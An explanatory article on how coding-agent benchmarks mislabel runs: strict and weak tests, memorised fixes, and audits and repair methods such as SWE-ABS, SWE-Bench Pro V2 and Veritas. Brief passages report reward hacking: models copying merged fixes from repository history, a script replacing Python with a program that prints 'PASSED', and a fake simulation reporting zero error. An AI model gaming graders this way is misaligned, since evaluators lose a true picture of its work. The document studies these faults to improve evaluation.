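The tests for django-14725 require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task statement doesn't explicitly ask for. A programmer working from the statement could add the same feature under a different name and fail the tests. GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, noted in its written reasoning that Django might have gained an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. It had evidently learned about the feature from later Django releases, which gave it the name missing from the statement.

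A patch that passes this way may well be correct, so the pass is not a wrong accept, but it distorts comparisons between models. Two models can write equally good patches, yet the one whose training data included the release notes gets the higher score. The more often other models fail such a task, the greater the advantage of having seen the fix.

OpenAI noticed that models might be solving tasks from memory when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's review had judged almost impossible. Memory may not explain all 31, since an agent can also guess a name the tests expect or infer it from similar code in the repository. To test for memory directly, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Further models judged the answers and checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact reference patch for one Django task from a short snippet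 of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from an Astropy fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a task statement and its patch when given little more than the task's identifier.

This shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks. We can't tell how many of their passes depended on having seen them, because OpenAI doesn't compare success rates with and without the remembered detail.

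### An audit with executed patches: SWE-Gym-Verified

OpenAI's reviewers judged the tests by reading them. Zhang and colleagues also required an actual correct patch that the tests reject. They audited SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 tasks for training coding agents, built in the same way as SWE-bench. Their results, from November 2026, are the most detailed measurement of wrongful rejections so far.

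Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each running in its own company's coding agent, read every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests and judged whether a correct patch could fail it. An assertion is a single check, such as "the function returns false for 1900". The models saw the reference solution and the surrounding code, but not how often any model had solved the task, so a low success rate couldn't bias them toward calling its tests too strict.

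If either model suspected an assertion, each model's agent wrote a patch that follows the issue but differs from the reference solution in the suspect detail, and ran the hidden tests on it. If the tests reject such a patch, that is evidence that they are too strict, just as a test in TestJack can be evidence that a patch is wrong. The models reviewed each other's patches and debated the case in 374 tasks, mostly because they disagreed or were unsure. They cleared 171 of those tasks.

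The models judged the assertions of 2,001 tasks. In 1,091 of these tasks (55%), a test rejects a patch that at least one model considered reasonable. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts. About half of the flawed tasks involve behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. Unstated interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices are each involved in about a fifth.

#### How much the witnesses prove

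Running a witness proves that the tests reject it, but a model still had to judge whether the patch was a reasonable reading of the issue. In most cases, the same model had written the patch. Both models judged the same executed patch in only 85 of the confirmed cases. In another 810 tasks, however, the two models wrote separate patches that failed the same test, which is better evidence than one model's opinion of its own patch. The patches also rarely had other defects, since 92.1% passed every test except those with a suspect assertion.

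A task from MONAI, a medical imaging library, led to a disagreement that running the code can't settle. The issue describes a conversion function that adds an unwanted dimension to arrays that have none, and it identifies the cause with an example that uses the plain number 2. The hidden test also converts the plain number 5, so a patch that repairs the function only for arrays will fail. One model judged that the issue is about arrays and that testing a plain number goes beyond it. The other judged that a patch doesn't resolve the issue unless it fixes the identified cause. Zhang and colleagues count this among the 128 contested verdicts.

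Two of the authors also checked a sample by hand without knowing the verdicts. They agreed that the issue and the code do not determine the answer for 33 of 45 suspect assertions (73%). Of 30 comparison assertions from tasks that had passed the audit, one author judged three to be undetermined and the other judged one to be. If 73% of all the verdicts were right, the share of flawed tasks would be about 40% instead of 55%. The real correction is probably smaller, because all 12 disputed assertions came from tasks that the test model sometimes solved. Most of the flawed tasks are ones that it never solved, and the two authors upheld all eight verdicts they sampled from those.

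The audit seems to miss few flawed tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran the full procedure on 79 randomly chosen cleared tasks and found a suspected flaw in only two.

#### Unsolved tasks are often mislabelled

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, attempted each task eight times. Zhang and colleagues then drew a sample of 512 original tasks for a training experiment. Of the 77 sampled tasks that the model never solved, 74% had a strict test that no acceptable change to the statement could repair, compared with 20% of the 435 that it sometimes solved.

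Overall, that is 28% of the sample, well below the 55% for the whole collection. Zhang and colleagues had already removed vague statements and defective pull requests from the pool, and they limited never-solved tasks to 15% of the sample, although these made up 54% of the pool. The two figures are also based on different definitions of a flaw. Including the tasks that Zhang and colleagues later repaired raises the shares to 83% and 28%.

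The gap is just as clear among tasks with a single fail-to-pass test, at 62% against 12%, so it doesn't depend on harder tasks having more tests, any of which could be too strict. It also appears with labels that people had assigned for the *PAIChecker* study, at 61% against 21%. When the model got 16 more attempts with a larger budget, 79% of the tasks it still couldn't solve had a strict test, compared with 34% of those it solved at least once.

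When a model's success rate on a task in this collection is zero, the reason is more often a test that would reject a correct solution than a task that is too hard for the model. Developers who train agents often assume the task is too hard. The balance could change with a stronger model, which would leave a different set of tasks unsolved.

#### Stating the missing requirement

If a strict test causes the failures, telling the model what the test requires should remove many of them. In another Moto task, a user reports that deleting a permission that doesn't exist raises no error, though Amazon's service raises one. The hidden test requires the message "No policy is associated with the given resource", which the issue doesn't give. Qwen3.5-9B solved the original task in none of eight attempts. After Zhang and colleagues added one sentence with the required message, it solved the task in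 seven.

Across 154 repaired tasks, successes per task rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight. Chance doesn't explain the increase, because a second measurement on 92 tasks whose statements hadn't changed gave the same average as the first.

Some of the gain may come from hints in the repairs. In a task from DVC, a tool for managing data files, the issue concerns metrics and plots, but the test calls a function named `DvcTree.open`. The repair has to name that function, which also tells the agent where in the code the fix belongs. Successes on this task also rose from zero to seven, but it's unclear how many came from the hint. The repaired tasks are also a selected group, because only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed all the checks, including one that rejected any addition that revealed the solution. The experiment therefore doesn't test the verdicts on the other 900 or so flawed tasks.

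#### Wrong accepts in the same tasks

Tasks without strict tests can still have weak ones. Zhang and colleagues measured their 26.1% rate of wrong accepts on 1,854 distinct passing patches for tasks that had passed the audit. They counted a patch as wrong only if both models called it incorrect and a script confirmed that it broke something. The script had to give the same output with the original code and the reference solution, but a different output with the patch.

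This rule can't detect an incomplete fix, because the original code doesn't do the missing part either. Another 37.3% of the patches remained undetermined, including 172 that both models judged wrong but couldn't refute with a script. Both models accepted only the remaining 36.6%. Between 19% and 36% of the passing patches were wrong at every level of difficulty, so wrongly accepted patches don't cluster in the unsolved tasks the way strict tests do. A developer who discards hard tasks to remove bad labels will therefore keep most of the wrongly accepted patches.

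### Three audits of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI advised other developers to move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in July, after estimating in an audit that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on their statements, their tests and the records of models' attempts. Two separate reviews then checked these tasks. In one, AI agents investigated each task in its repository several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one broken task from Open Library. Its statement specifies one space where the hidden test requires two, so an agent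 that follows the instructions fails.

Models can still pass some of the tasks counted as "broken" here. OpenAI reports that the highest pass rate at the time was 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests account for some of those passes, and lucky guesses or memorized fixes may account for others. Models also copied fixes, which contain all the names the tests expect. VentureBeat reported in May that the repositories in SWE-bench Pro came with their full version history, and that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the merged fix there in more than 12% of the runs that one audit reviewed.

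That audit came from Datacurve, a startup that had just released DeepSWE as an alternative to SWE-bench Pro. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. On SWE-bench Pro, the tests accepted wrong patches in 8.5% of cases and rejected correct ones in 24%.

The 8.5% and 24% must both be shares of all the reviewed runs, about 900 in total, because they add up to about 32%, the share of those runs that VentureBeat says the tests misjudged. Its statement that the tests "rejected correct implementations 24 percent of the time" makes the 24% sound like a share of the correct patches. If half of the runs passed, for example, 17% of the passes and 48% of the failures would be mislabelled.

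| Audit | Tasks reviewed | Percentages are shares of | Strict tests and other faults | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents with a researcher | 286 suspicious tasks | All 731 tasks | 23.3% | 4.1% |
| OpenAI, engineers | The same 286 | All 731 tasks | 24.7% | 9.4% |
| Datacurve | 30 random tasks | All runs | 24% (wrong rejects) | 8.5% (wrong accepts) |

For OpenAI, the strict-tests column covers all faulty tasks except those whose main fault was weak tests, so it also includes tasks with unstated requirements or misleading statements. The agents and the engineers nearly agree on this figure and differ mostly on weak tests.

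Datacurve's 24% is close to OpenAI's remainder, but that may be a coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. The 900 runs also cover only 30 tasks, each contributing about 3.3% of the runs, so eight tasks with very strict tests could account for the whole 24%.

A third audit, done soon after OpenAI's recommendation in February, found instead that the most common fault was tests that were too lenient. An independent reviewer checked 100 random tasks with Claude's help. In one task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. The reviewer also found tests that reject correct patches. In a task from Flipt, the developers had mistakenly made an "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of", and the tests expect the wrong result.

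#### Why they disagree

Part of the difference comes from how the auditors chose their tasks. OpenAI's filter drew on records of failed attempts, so it was more likely to find strict tests than weak ones, which let incorrect patches pass. OpenAI didn't review the other 445 tasks, so its figures leave out any weak tests among them. It also counted each task under its main fault, so a task with both a strict and a weak test may appear only once.

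The reviewer of the 100 tasks instead counted requirements that no test checks. SWE-bench Pro has many of these because its developers added a list of requirements to each statement to make strict tests fair, and these lists often contain details of the reference solution that the tests never use. Each such detail makes P larger without changing T, so tests that were adequate for the original issue now count as weak. An untested detail leads to a wrong accept only if an agent gets it wrong, whereas a strict test can reject every run that makes a different choice from the reference solution. Most tasks can therefore have weak tests while most mislabelled runs are wrong rejects.

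Datacurve's judge probably missed some wrong patches too. On DeepSWE, Datacurve's own benchmark, it found that the tests wrongly accepted only 0.3% of runs and wrongly rejected 1.1%, but TestJack refuted about 20% of all runs there. On SWE-bench Pro, TestJack refuted 15%, well above the 8.5% that Datacurve's judge counted as wrong accepts. The models differed, and TestJack may have refuted some correct patches, but gaps this large suggest that the judge overlooked subtle mistakes. Such leniency could also inflate the 24% figure for wrong rejects, because the judge would mistake some patches that deserved to fail for correct ones, although the 1.1% on DeepSWE suggests that this happened rarely.

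Datacurve had a commercial interest in the result and benefited from it. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents by mid-June, because models could copy solutions from the version history. Datacurve did publish its tasks and all the runs, so others can recheck the verdicts.

Strict tests are a major cause of wrong labels among failed runs. OpenAI and Datacurve agree on this despite using different methods. The evidence doesn't show which fault affects more tasks.

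### Finding strict tests from the text alone

All of these audits needed engineers, model attempts or executed patches. In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu tried to find strict tests using only the task statement and the tests. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol whether every correct fix by a competent developer would pass, assuming the developer knew the project and had read the statement but had not seen the tests or the original fix.

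The models score each task from 1 to 4. A score of 3 means the tests accept only one of several valid results, such as an exact message. A score of 4 means the tests check how the developers wrote the fix, for example by calling a private function. Aggarwal and Hu flag a task only if both models give it at least a 3.

They tested the method on 206 tasks they hadn't used to develop the instructions. Earlier reviewers had found the tests too strict for 112 of these, and the method flagged 89% of them. For the other 94, three annotators had all approved the tests. At least 90% of the leading agents solve each of these 94 tasks, and their patches differ. The method flagged 4% of this second group, while GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have flagged 18%.

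Both groups consist of clear cases, so the method's accuracy on doubtful tasks is unknown. It also works less well on SWE-bench Pro, where it caught 78% of the known strict tests, compared with 97% of those from the original SWE-bench. In all four false alarms, the tests do require something that the statement leaves open, such as a fixed order for a list. But nearly all agents make the same choice as the developers, so hardly any fail because of the extra requirement.

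On the full benchmarks, the method flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The Verified figure is consistent with the lower bound of 16.4% from OpenAI's audit. The top 30 entries on the Verified leaderboard solve, on average, 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

A low success rate could just mean that the flagged tasks are hard. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the suspect requirements in the tests, and checked that the original code still failed the loosened tests and the reference solution still passed them. They then ran the loosened tests on 2,186 patches from the leading agents, all of which had failed only the fail-to-pass tests of flagged tasks, and 61% passed.

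Loosening any test lets more patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu needed a comparison. They told the model to loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the loosened test accepted wrong patches. When the model was allowed to leave the tests alone, it changed none in these 79 tasks. With the same instructions, it loosened the tests of 82 of the 108 flagged tasks that had patches to rerun, and 49% of those patches passed.

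The gap between flagged and unflagged tasks is convincing, although Claude Opus 5.5 was both a judge and the editor of the tests, so its two verdicts aren't independent. The 61% is an upper limit on the share of correct patches among the failures, because some loosened tests allow too much. One, in a pylint task, accepts any absolute path that contains the word "pylint", so it would pass a patch that uses `/tmp/pylint`, though nothing in the issue supports that path.

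## Repairing tests and task statements

Maintainers can repair a weak test by adding another that checks the behaviour it misses. They can repair a strict test by loosening it or by adding its unstated requirement to the task statement. Either way, they have to decide again what the task requires, so a repair can introduce the opposite error.

### New tests from a language model: UTBoost

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to strengthen SWE-bench's tests automatically. The researchers gave GPT-4o the issue, the original tests and an outline of the project's files. The model selected the files, then the functions, then the lines where new tests belonged, and wrote 61 versions per task for about $1.60. The researchers ran the new tests on the reference solution and on agents' patches that had already passed. When a patch behaved differently from the reference solution,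 two of them read the tests and the patch and decided whether the original tests were too weak.

In a task from the plotting library seaborn, a curve-fitting function must handle missing values in its inputs x and y. In the original test, both inputs have missing values. A patch from an IBM agent removes the missing values from each input separately and raises an error if the two then differ in length. The patch passes the original test but fails when only x has a missing value.

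Yu and colleagues found weak tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, and in 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 170 of 599 accepted patches in Lite (28.4%) and 92 of 584 in Verified (15.7%). These percentages cover only the tasks where the method found weak tests, so they are not error rates for the whole benchmarks.

They also found that SWE-bench misreads some test results. It extracts them from a log with text patterns, which misread entries that run over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. A corrected log reader changed the recorded tests of more than half the tasks and exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified. The published total of 345 wrong patches combines both repairs. In Verified, the corrected log reader exposed nearly half of the 169 wrong patches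 without any new test.

After both repairs, 18 of 44 agents changed rank on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified, though scores changed little. The top two agents on Verified, Amazon's and devlo, had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, and both dropped to 53.6%.

### Running a line without checking its result

Programmers often measure coverage, the share of a project's lines that its tests run, to see where it needs more tests. But a line can run without any test checking what it produced. A test that calls `is_leap_year(2000)` and ignores the answer gives the same coverage as one that checks that the answer is "true".

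Mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s, measures whether tests catch errors. The tester puts a small error into correct code, such as a minus in place of a plus, and runs the tests. If they all still pass, the altered version is called a "surviving mutant" and points to behaviour that no test checks.

*SWE-ABS* gives an example from the astronomy library Astropy, involving a file format in which "NO" marks a missing value and can be written in any mix of upper and lower case. The reference solution converts each value to upper case before comparing it with "NO". A mutant accepts only "NO" and "no", so it can't handle "No". The existing tests run the altered line but still pass, because "NO" and "no" are the only spellings they contain.

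Some mutants aren't wrong. In a Matplotlib task, a model's stated plan was to break the handling of grid lines, but its code differed from the reference solution only by a missing comment. Such a mutant can't show whether the tests catch errors. Worse, if someone mistakes a different but acceptable choice in a mutant for an error, the test they write to reject it will be too strict.

### Adversarial strengthening: SWE-ABS

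The SWE-ABS pipeline uses both coverage and mutants. GPT-5 first writes tests from the issue, the reference solution and the original tests, then revises any that depend on the reference's exact wording or implementation. Next, a program traces which nearby lines affect the changed code or depend on it, and GPT-5 writes tests for any of those lines that no test has run yet.

The model then writes up to two mutants per task that pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it behaves like the reference solution. The pipeline adds a test to reject each wrong mutant that the tests still accept, and loosens any test that rejects a harmless mutant.

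| Tests in use | Tasks where an accepted patch now fails | Average fall in agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| First generated tests | 190 of 500 | 10.3 points |
| With tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With tests against mutants | 251 | 14.6 points |

Most of the effect came from the first step, in which a capable model wrote more tests. Covering more lines added only 8 tasks, while the mutants added 53.

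The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches, in 10 tasks.

In the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, *SWE-ABS* attributes 46% of a sample of 100 overturned patches to wrong logic, 29% to incomplete fixes, 13% to confusion between data types and 12% to mishandled edge cases. The March preprint gives 35% for incomplete fixes and 7% for data types, so the categories are loose. One Django task concerns a "Save as new" button, which should appear for users who may add records. An agent's patch also required permission to change records, and no original test included a user who could add records but not change them. In a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, a patch turned the valid expression `A[()]` into `A[]`,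 which isn't valid Python.

All 30 agents changed rank. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. The new leader, at 65.4%, was live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro, and Bloop rose from 25th to 14th. Many of the new ranks depend on very small differences, since only three tasks separate fourth place from sixth.

The pipeline's safeguards missed many overly strict tests, and the researchers had to correct the tests of 53 tasks by hand. Leaving out those tasks instead of correcting their tests reduces the number of overturned patches to 1,683. Almost a quarter of the overturned patches therefore come from tasks whose generated tests were at first too strict.

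Some of the remaining rejections are also doubtful. One Django task involves passing the database password to another program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The reference solution converts the password to text first. Twenty-five accepted patches don't, and they fail a new test that uses a numeric password. *SWE-ABS* presents this as a leading example of a wrong accept, but the issue as summarised there never mentions non-text passwords, so the conversion may be an incidental precaution.

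Tests written in advance also miss many mistakes that agents actually make. When Yao and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to DeepSWE and two other benchmarks, it rejected 8.5% of the passing runs and found only about a tenth of the runs that TestJack had refuted.

### A test that copies the reference solution

One of the 53 corrected tasks comes from pytest, a testing tool. Under a strict setting, pytest crashed when it displayed a parameter made of raw bytes. The reference solution shortens the displayed value to 42 characters, although the function it uses allows 240 by default and the issue doesn't specify a limit. A generated test nevertheless required at most 42 characters.

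A simplified example with two invented patches shows how such a test can remove one error and create another. Suppose the original test displays only a short value of ordinary letters. Patch A first converts the bytes to text, which crashes if they don't form valid text. Patch B displays up to 240 characters and is correct. A new test displays 100 bytes, including an invalid one, and requires the output to be no longer than the reference solution's. A looser test requires only that pytest display the value without crashing.

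| Patch | Original test | New test with the 42-character limit | New test without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A, wrong | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| B, correct | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The test with the limit corrects the verdict on A but wrongly rejects B. It gives the expected results on the reference solution and on A, so the fault shows up only when someone tries a different correct patch.

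As with TestJack's witnesses, the reference solution has to pass every new test, so neither version could reveal a mistake in the reference. *SWE-ABS* instructs the model to "adjust the inputs or expected outputs" if a test fails on the reference. Suppose the developers' own leap-year fix had returned false for 2000. A new test that expected true would fail, the model might change the expected answer to false, and the benchmark would reject every correct patch. The human reviewers in UTBoost could have noticed such a mistake because they looked at both patches whenever the results differed.

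### Restating the tasks: SWE-Bench Pro V2

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (October 2026) changed the task statements and left the hidden tests almost entirely alone. In the notation from the first section, they expanded P (what the task requires) to include everything that T (the tests) already checked.

After earlier rounds of automated checks and corrections, AI agents looked for remaining faults in two ways. One agent compared each task's statement with its tests and reference solution without running anything. This flagged 161 tasks. Four combinations of agent and model also attempted every task, and a language model judged whether the agent or the task was at fault for each failure. This flagged another 39 tasks.

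Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 flagged tasks, about two hours per task. If a hidden test checked a behaviour of the reference solution, the task statement had to mention that behaviour, but not how the reference implements it. If a task could be fixed only by changing its tests, the engineers removed it.

In one task, a security scanner called vuls has to list the applications on a Mac. If the scanner can't read an application's name, it should use the name of the application's folder. Two of the agents did this and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expects `Sample`. The engineers added to the task statement that the scanner should drop the `.app` ending. All five systems tested afterwards solved the task, which no system had solved before.

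To check an edit, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new statement. The edit was accepted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A pass is good evidence that the new statement is sufficient, though one engineer's success doesn't show that every reasonable reading would lead to a passing solution. Dan and colleagues say that this check covered every revised statement, but they don't describe it in their account of a final review, which changed another 116 statements.

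In total they repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, which left 642.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 |
| Statement contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Statement gives away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Weak tests | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading scripts or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

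Of the 480 tasks, 223 needed changes only to their grading files, so the total doesn't mean that two thirds of the statements or tests were wrong. The first two rows, which cover the strict tests, add up to 156 tasks, or 21% of the benchmark, close to the 23–25% that OpenAI attributed to faults other than weak tests.

Faulty grading scripts can also reject correct work. The old grader couldn't install the hidden tests if an agent had edited a data file that the tests also change, even when every correct solution had to edit that file. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 together failed 44 runs for this reason before the repair and none after it. The old grader could also accept fraudulent work, because it ran inside the environment the agent had just used. A script that replaced Python with a program that prints "PASSED" got full marks without changing the project's code. The new grader applies only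 the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the environment.

Restating a requirement can reveal too much of the solution. One original task statement for Tutanota, an email program, identified the block of error-handling code to change. The repaired version only describes which error should reach the user's login data and how the program should translate it. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks whose tests depend on how the developers wrote the code, because a fair statement would have had to reveal the solution.

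The repair did little for weak tests, since only one task gained a new check. In one of the discarded tasks, from Flipt, a new cache passed the tests even if it never stored or returned anything. Dan and colleagues found weak tests in 34 tasks altogether, but SWE-ABS had rejected previously accepted patches in 97 of the 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks it examined. Even if some of those rejections are mistaken, the engineers probably missed many weak tests.

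Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the repaired tasks, and every task has at least one system that passes it. Dan and colleagues take this as confirmation that every task is solvable, and it does show that the tests no longer require anything an agent can't guess or work out. But a patch can pass without doing everything the task statement requires, so many of the model's passing patches may be incomplete.

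### Checking the grader with known submissions

On every task in the repaired benchmark, the reference solution passes and an empty submission fails. This check, like the before-and-after check in the original SWE-bench, rules out little more than a grader that accepts everything or rejects everything.

In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) confirmed that an empty submission failed every task in their benchmark of software restoration and reconstruction. They still found 28 faults in their graders, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model.

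One of the two wrong accepts occurred on a task that called for a fluid flow simulation. The grader relied on an accuracy figure reported by the program itself, so a 134-line program that simulated nothing passed by copying formulas from the task statement and reporting an error of zero. Liu and colleagues recommend that graders recompute such figures from the submitted results. They also suggest checking whether the task's prescribed method can reach the passing threshold, and investigating whenever independent solutions agree with each other but not with the grader.

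*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses two further kinds of submission whose correctness is known. The grader must reject near misses, which do almost everything right but break one requirement, and accept equivalents, which differ harmlessly from the reference solution.

In the leap-year example, a grader that tests only 1900 passes the two basic checks because it accepts the reference solution and rejects the original code. It fails the third check because it also accepts a near miss that treats every century year as an ordinary year. A grader that compares the submitted text with the reference solution's text would pass all three checks, but it would also reject the correct patch that calls Python's calendar library.

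If the reference solution is a list of actions, a program can produce near misses by removing one action or slightly changing a value, and equivalents by adding a step that only reads data. Zhang, Bai and colleagues also apply mutation testing to the grader by deleting one of its checks and seeing whether any of their submissions now gets the wrong verdict. If none does, the submissions aren't hard enough to test that check.

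A damaged solution can still be correct. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 reference solutions that had been cut short or had their output altered. Thirty-four of the 44 still met every requirement, often because the cut had removed only a printed message or a redundant check. The tests wrongly accepted the other ten, which came from six tasks. Counting all 44 as errors would have overstated the number of wrong accepts more than fourfold.

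### Tests written from scratch: DeepSWE

Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's tests by hand to check only what a program does, so that any program with the requested behavior passes, however it is built. This may explain why Datacurve found that the tests rejected so few correct programs.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues call DeepSWE's graders the strongest they examined. They then removed one block of changes at a time from each reference solution and ran the official tests on what was left. In 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these reduced solutions still got full marks. (They left out seven tasks where the reference solution didn't pass or gave inconsistent results.)

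They describe a solution with a missing block as "incomplete by construction", but the task may not require everything the reference solution contains. When they removed single lines instead, the tests for 50 tasks passed a reduced solution, and in at least 18 of these the missing line was only a comment or documentation. Some of the removed blocks may be unnecessary too, so 36 is an upper limit on the number of faulty tasks this experiment found. TestJack provides better evidence of weak tests here, because it refuted 43.5% of DeepSWE's passing runs with tests based on the task statements.

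### Writing a grader without a reference solution: Veritas

Many tasks collected from real work have neither tests nor a known solution. The Veritas system writes graders for them by giving an AI agent the task statement and the starting environment, but no reference solution, official tests or earlier attempts. The agent returns a program that marks a finished attempt as pass or fail.

Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent:

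- a list of the evidence the grader will have, such as the final files or a database before and after the attempt, with the rule that a recorded change counts for more than the agent's claim to have made it;
- a searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline service, for use when the grader can see the agent's conversation or actions;
- nine principles for writing graders, including one that each check should use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong.

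The system then tests the new grader. If it crashes or accepts an attempt known to be wrong, such as one that leaves the environment untouched, the agent gets one chance to rewrite the grader.

A grader can test a program without being given the correct answer, as in a task on locating damage in a metal plate. The submitted program receives signals from sensors on the plate and must return the position of the damage. Without Veritas's additions, the same agent produced a grader that only checked whether the answer lay somewhere on the plate, so it accepted a placeholder that always returned the centre. The Veritas grader altered the signals to simulate damage at three points it selected, then checked whether the program found them. It rejected the placeholder and accepted the reference solution.

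Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared the generated graders with the official ones on four benchmarks, using only official verdicts that had passed their checks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and counted a missing verdict as an error. With the model GLM-5.2, Veritas scored highest on all four benchmarks, from 0.465 on Terminal-Bench to 0.787 on τ²-bench. It beat the best of seven ordinary coding agents by between 0.03 and 0.08.

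That lead is uncertain. Zhang, Bai and colleagues ran each configuration only once for the main comparison, and when they repeated two configurations on τ²-bench, the scores changed by 0.04 and 0.08. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI's coding agent did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where they could compare the two. The additions may well help weaker agents, but the evidence for a general advantage is weak.

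The generated graders are also far too strict. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas rejected 97% of the empty submissions and 89% of the damaged solutions that the official tests reject, but it accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A grader written without a reference can't copy the reference's incidental choices, but its author also has no correct solution to test it on. Without the nine principles, the agent wrote more checks and rejected even more correct work on τ²-bench.

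A grader written to avoid being too strict can end up checking very little. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must work out which positions in six protein sequences carry an unnamed feature. Two ordinary coding agents wrote graders based on a guessed answer, and these rejected the correct solution. The Veritas graders only required well-formed answers that point to cysteine, the building block that carries the feature in all the examples, so they would have passed an agent that picked the wrong cysteines. They agreed with the official verdict on all seven test submissions, but the six wrong submissions had either no answer file or a damaged one.

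## Comparing a run with a single expected path or end state

Many agents work by calling tools, which are functions with a name and arguments, such as `read(file="dates.py")`. A reference can be a list of such calls or an expected end state. In both cases it describes one good way for the task to go, and the evaluator must decide how far a run may differ from it.

### The matching rules

The reference is a list of calls r₁, …, rₘ, and the run is a list of calls a₁, …, aₙ. Two calls match if they have the same name and, under stricter settings, the same arguments. M is the largest number of matching pairs that can be formed between the two lists if each call belongs to at most one pair. L is the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of matching calls that occurs in the same order in both lists, ignoring any calls in between.

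| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Exact match | n = m, and aᵢ matches rᵢ for every i |
| In-order match | L = m |
| Any-order match | M = m |
| Precision | M / n |
| Recall | M / m |
| LCS score | L / m or L / max(m, n) |

Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* describes all of these except the LCS score. A run that matches exactly also matches in order, and a run that matches in order also matches in any order. Extra calls lower precision, and missing calls lower recall. The F1 score, 2M / (m + n), combines precision and recall.

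Evaluators calculate the longest common subsequence (LCS) score differently. Mazzolenis and Zhang (2025), in *Agent WARPP*, divide the length of the LCS by the length of the reference, so extra calls don't affect the score. Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, divide it by the length of the longer list, which penalizes extra calls.

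The reference path for the leap-year task is search, read, edit, test. The table shows scores for four runs against this path, with one run scored under two settings.

| Run | Exact | In order | Any order | Precision | Recall | L / max(m, n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, read, read, edit, test | No | Yes | Yes | 4/5 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Search, read, test, edit | No | No | Yes | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
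| Reference order, wrong edit (names only) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reference order, wrong edit (arguments compared) | No | No | No | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Reference order, correct edit written differently (arguments compared) | No | No | No | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

A run with one extra read fails an exact match against the expected path. If an agent runs the tests before editing instead of after, it never checks its change, but the run still passes the any-order match, with perfect precision and recall.

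If the evaluator compares only tool names, the wrong edit matches perfectly. Comparing arguments exposes it, but then a correct edit worded differently from the reference gets the same low scores. This is less of a problem for a call like `refund(order=17)`, which has only one right argument. When the argument is code, the evaluator needs tests to determine whether it is correct. Names alone also reveal little about coding agents that search, read and test through a single command-line tool, because all those calls have the same name.

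#### Pairing the calls

The precision of 4/5 in the first row depends on pairing the calls one to one. Google Cloud instead counts how many of the run's calls appear anywhere in the reference. If the agent reads the same file twice, both reads count as matches and precision is 5/5, so an exact repeat doesn't lower precision.

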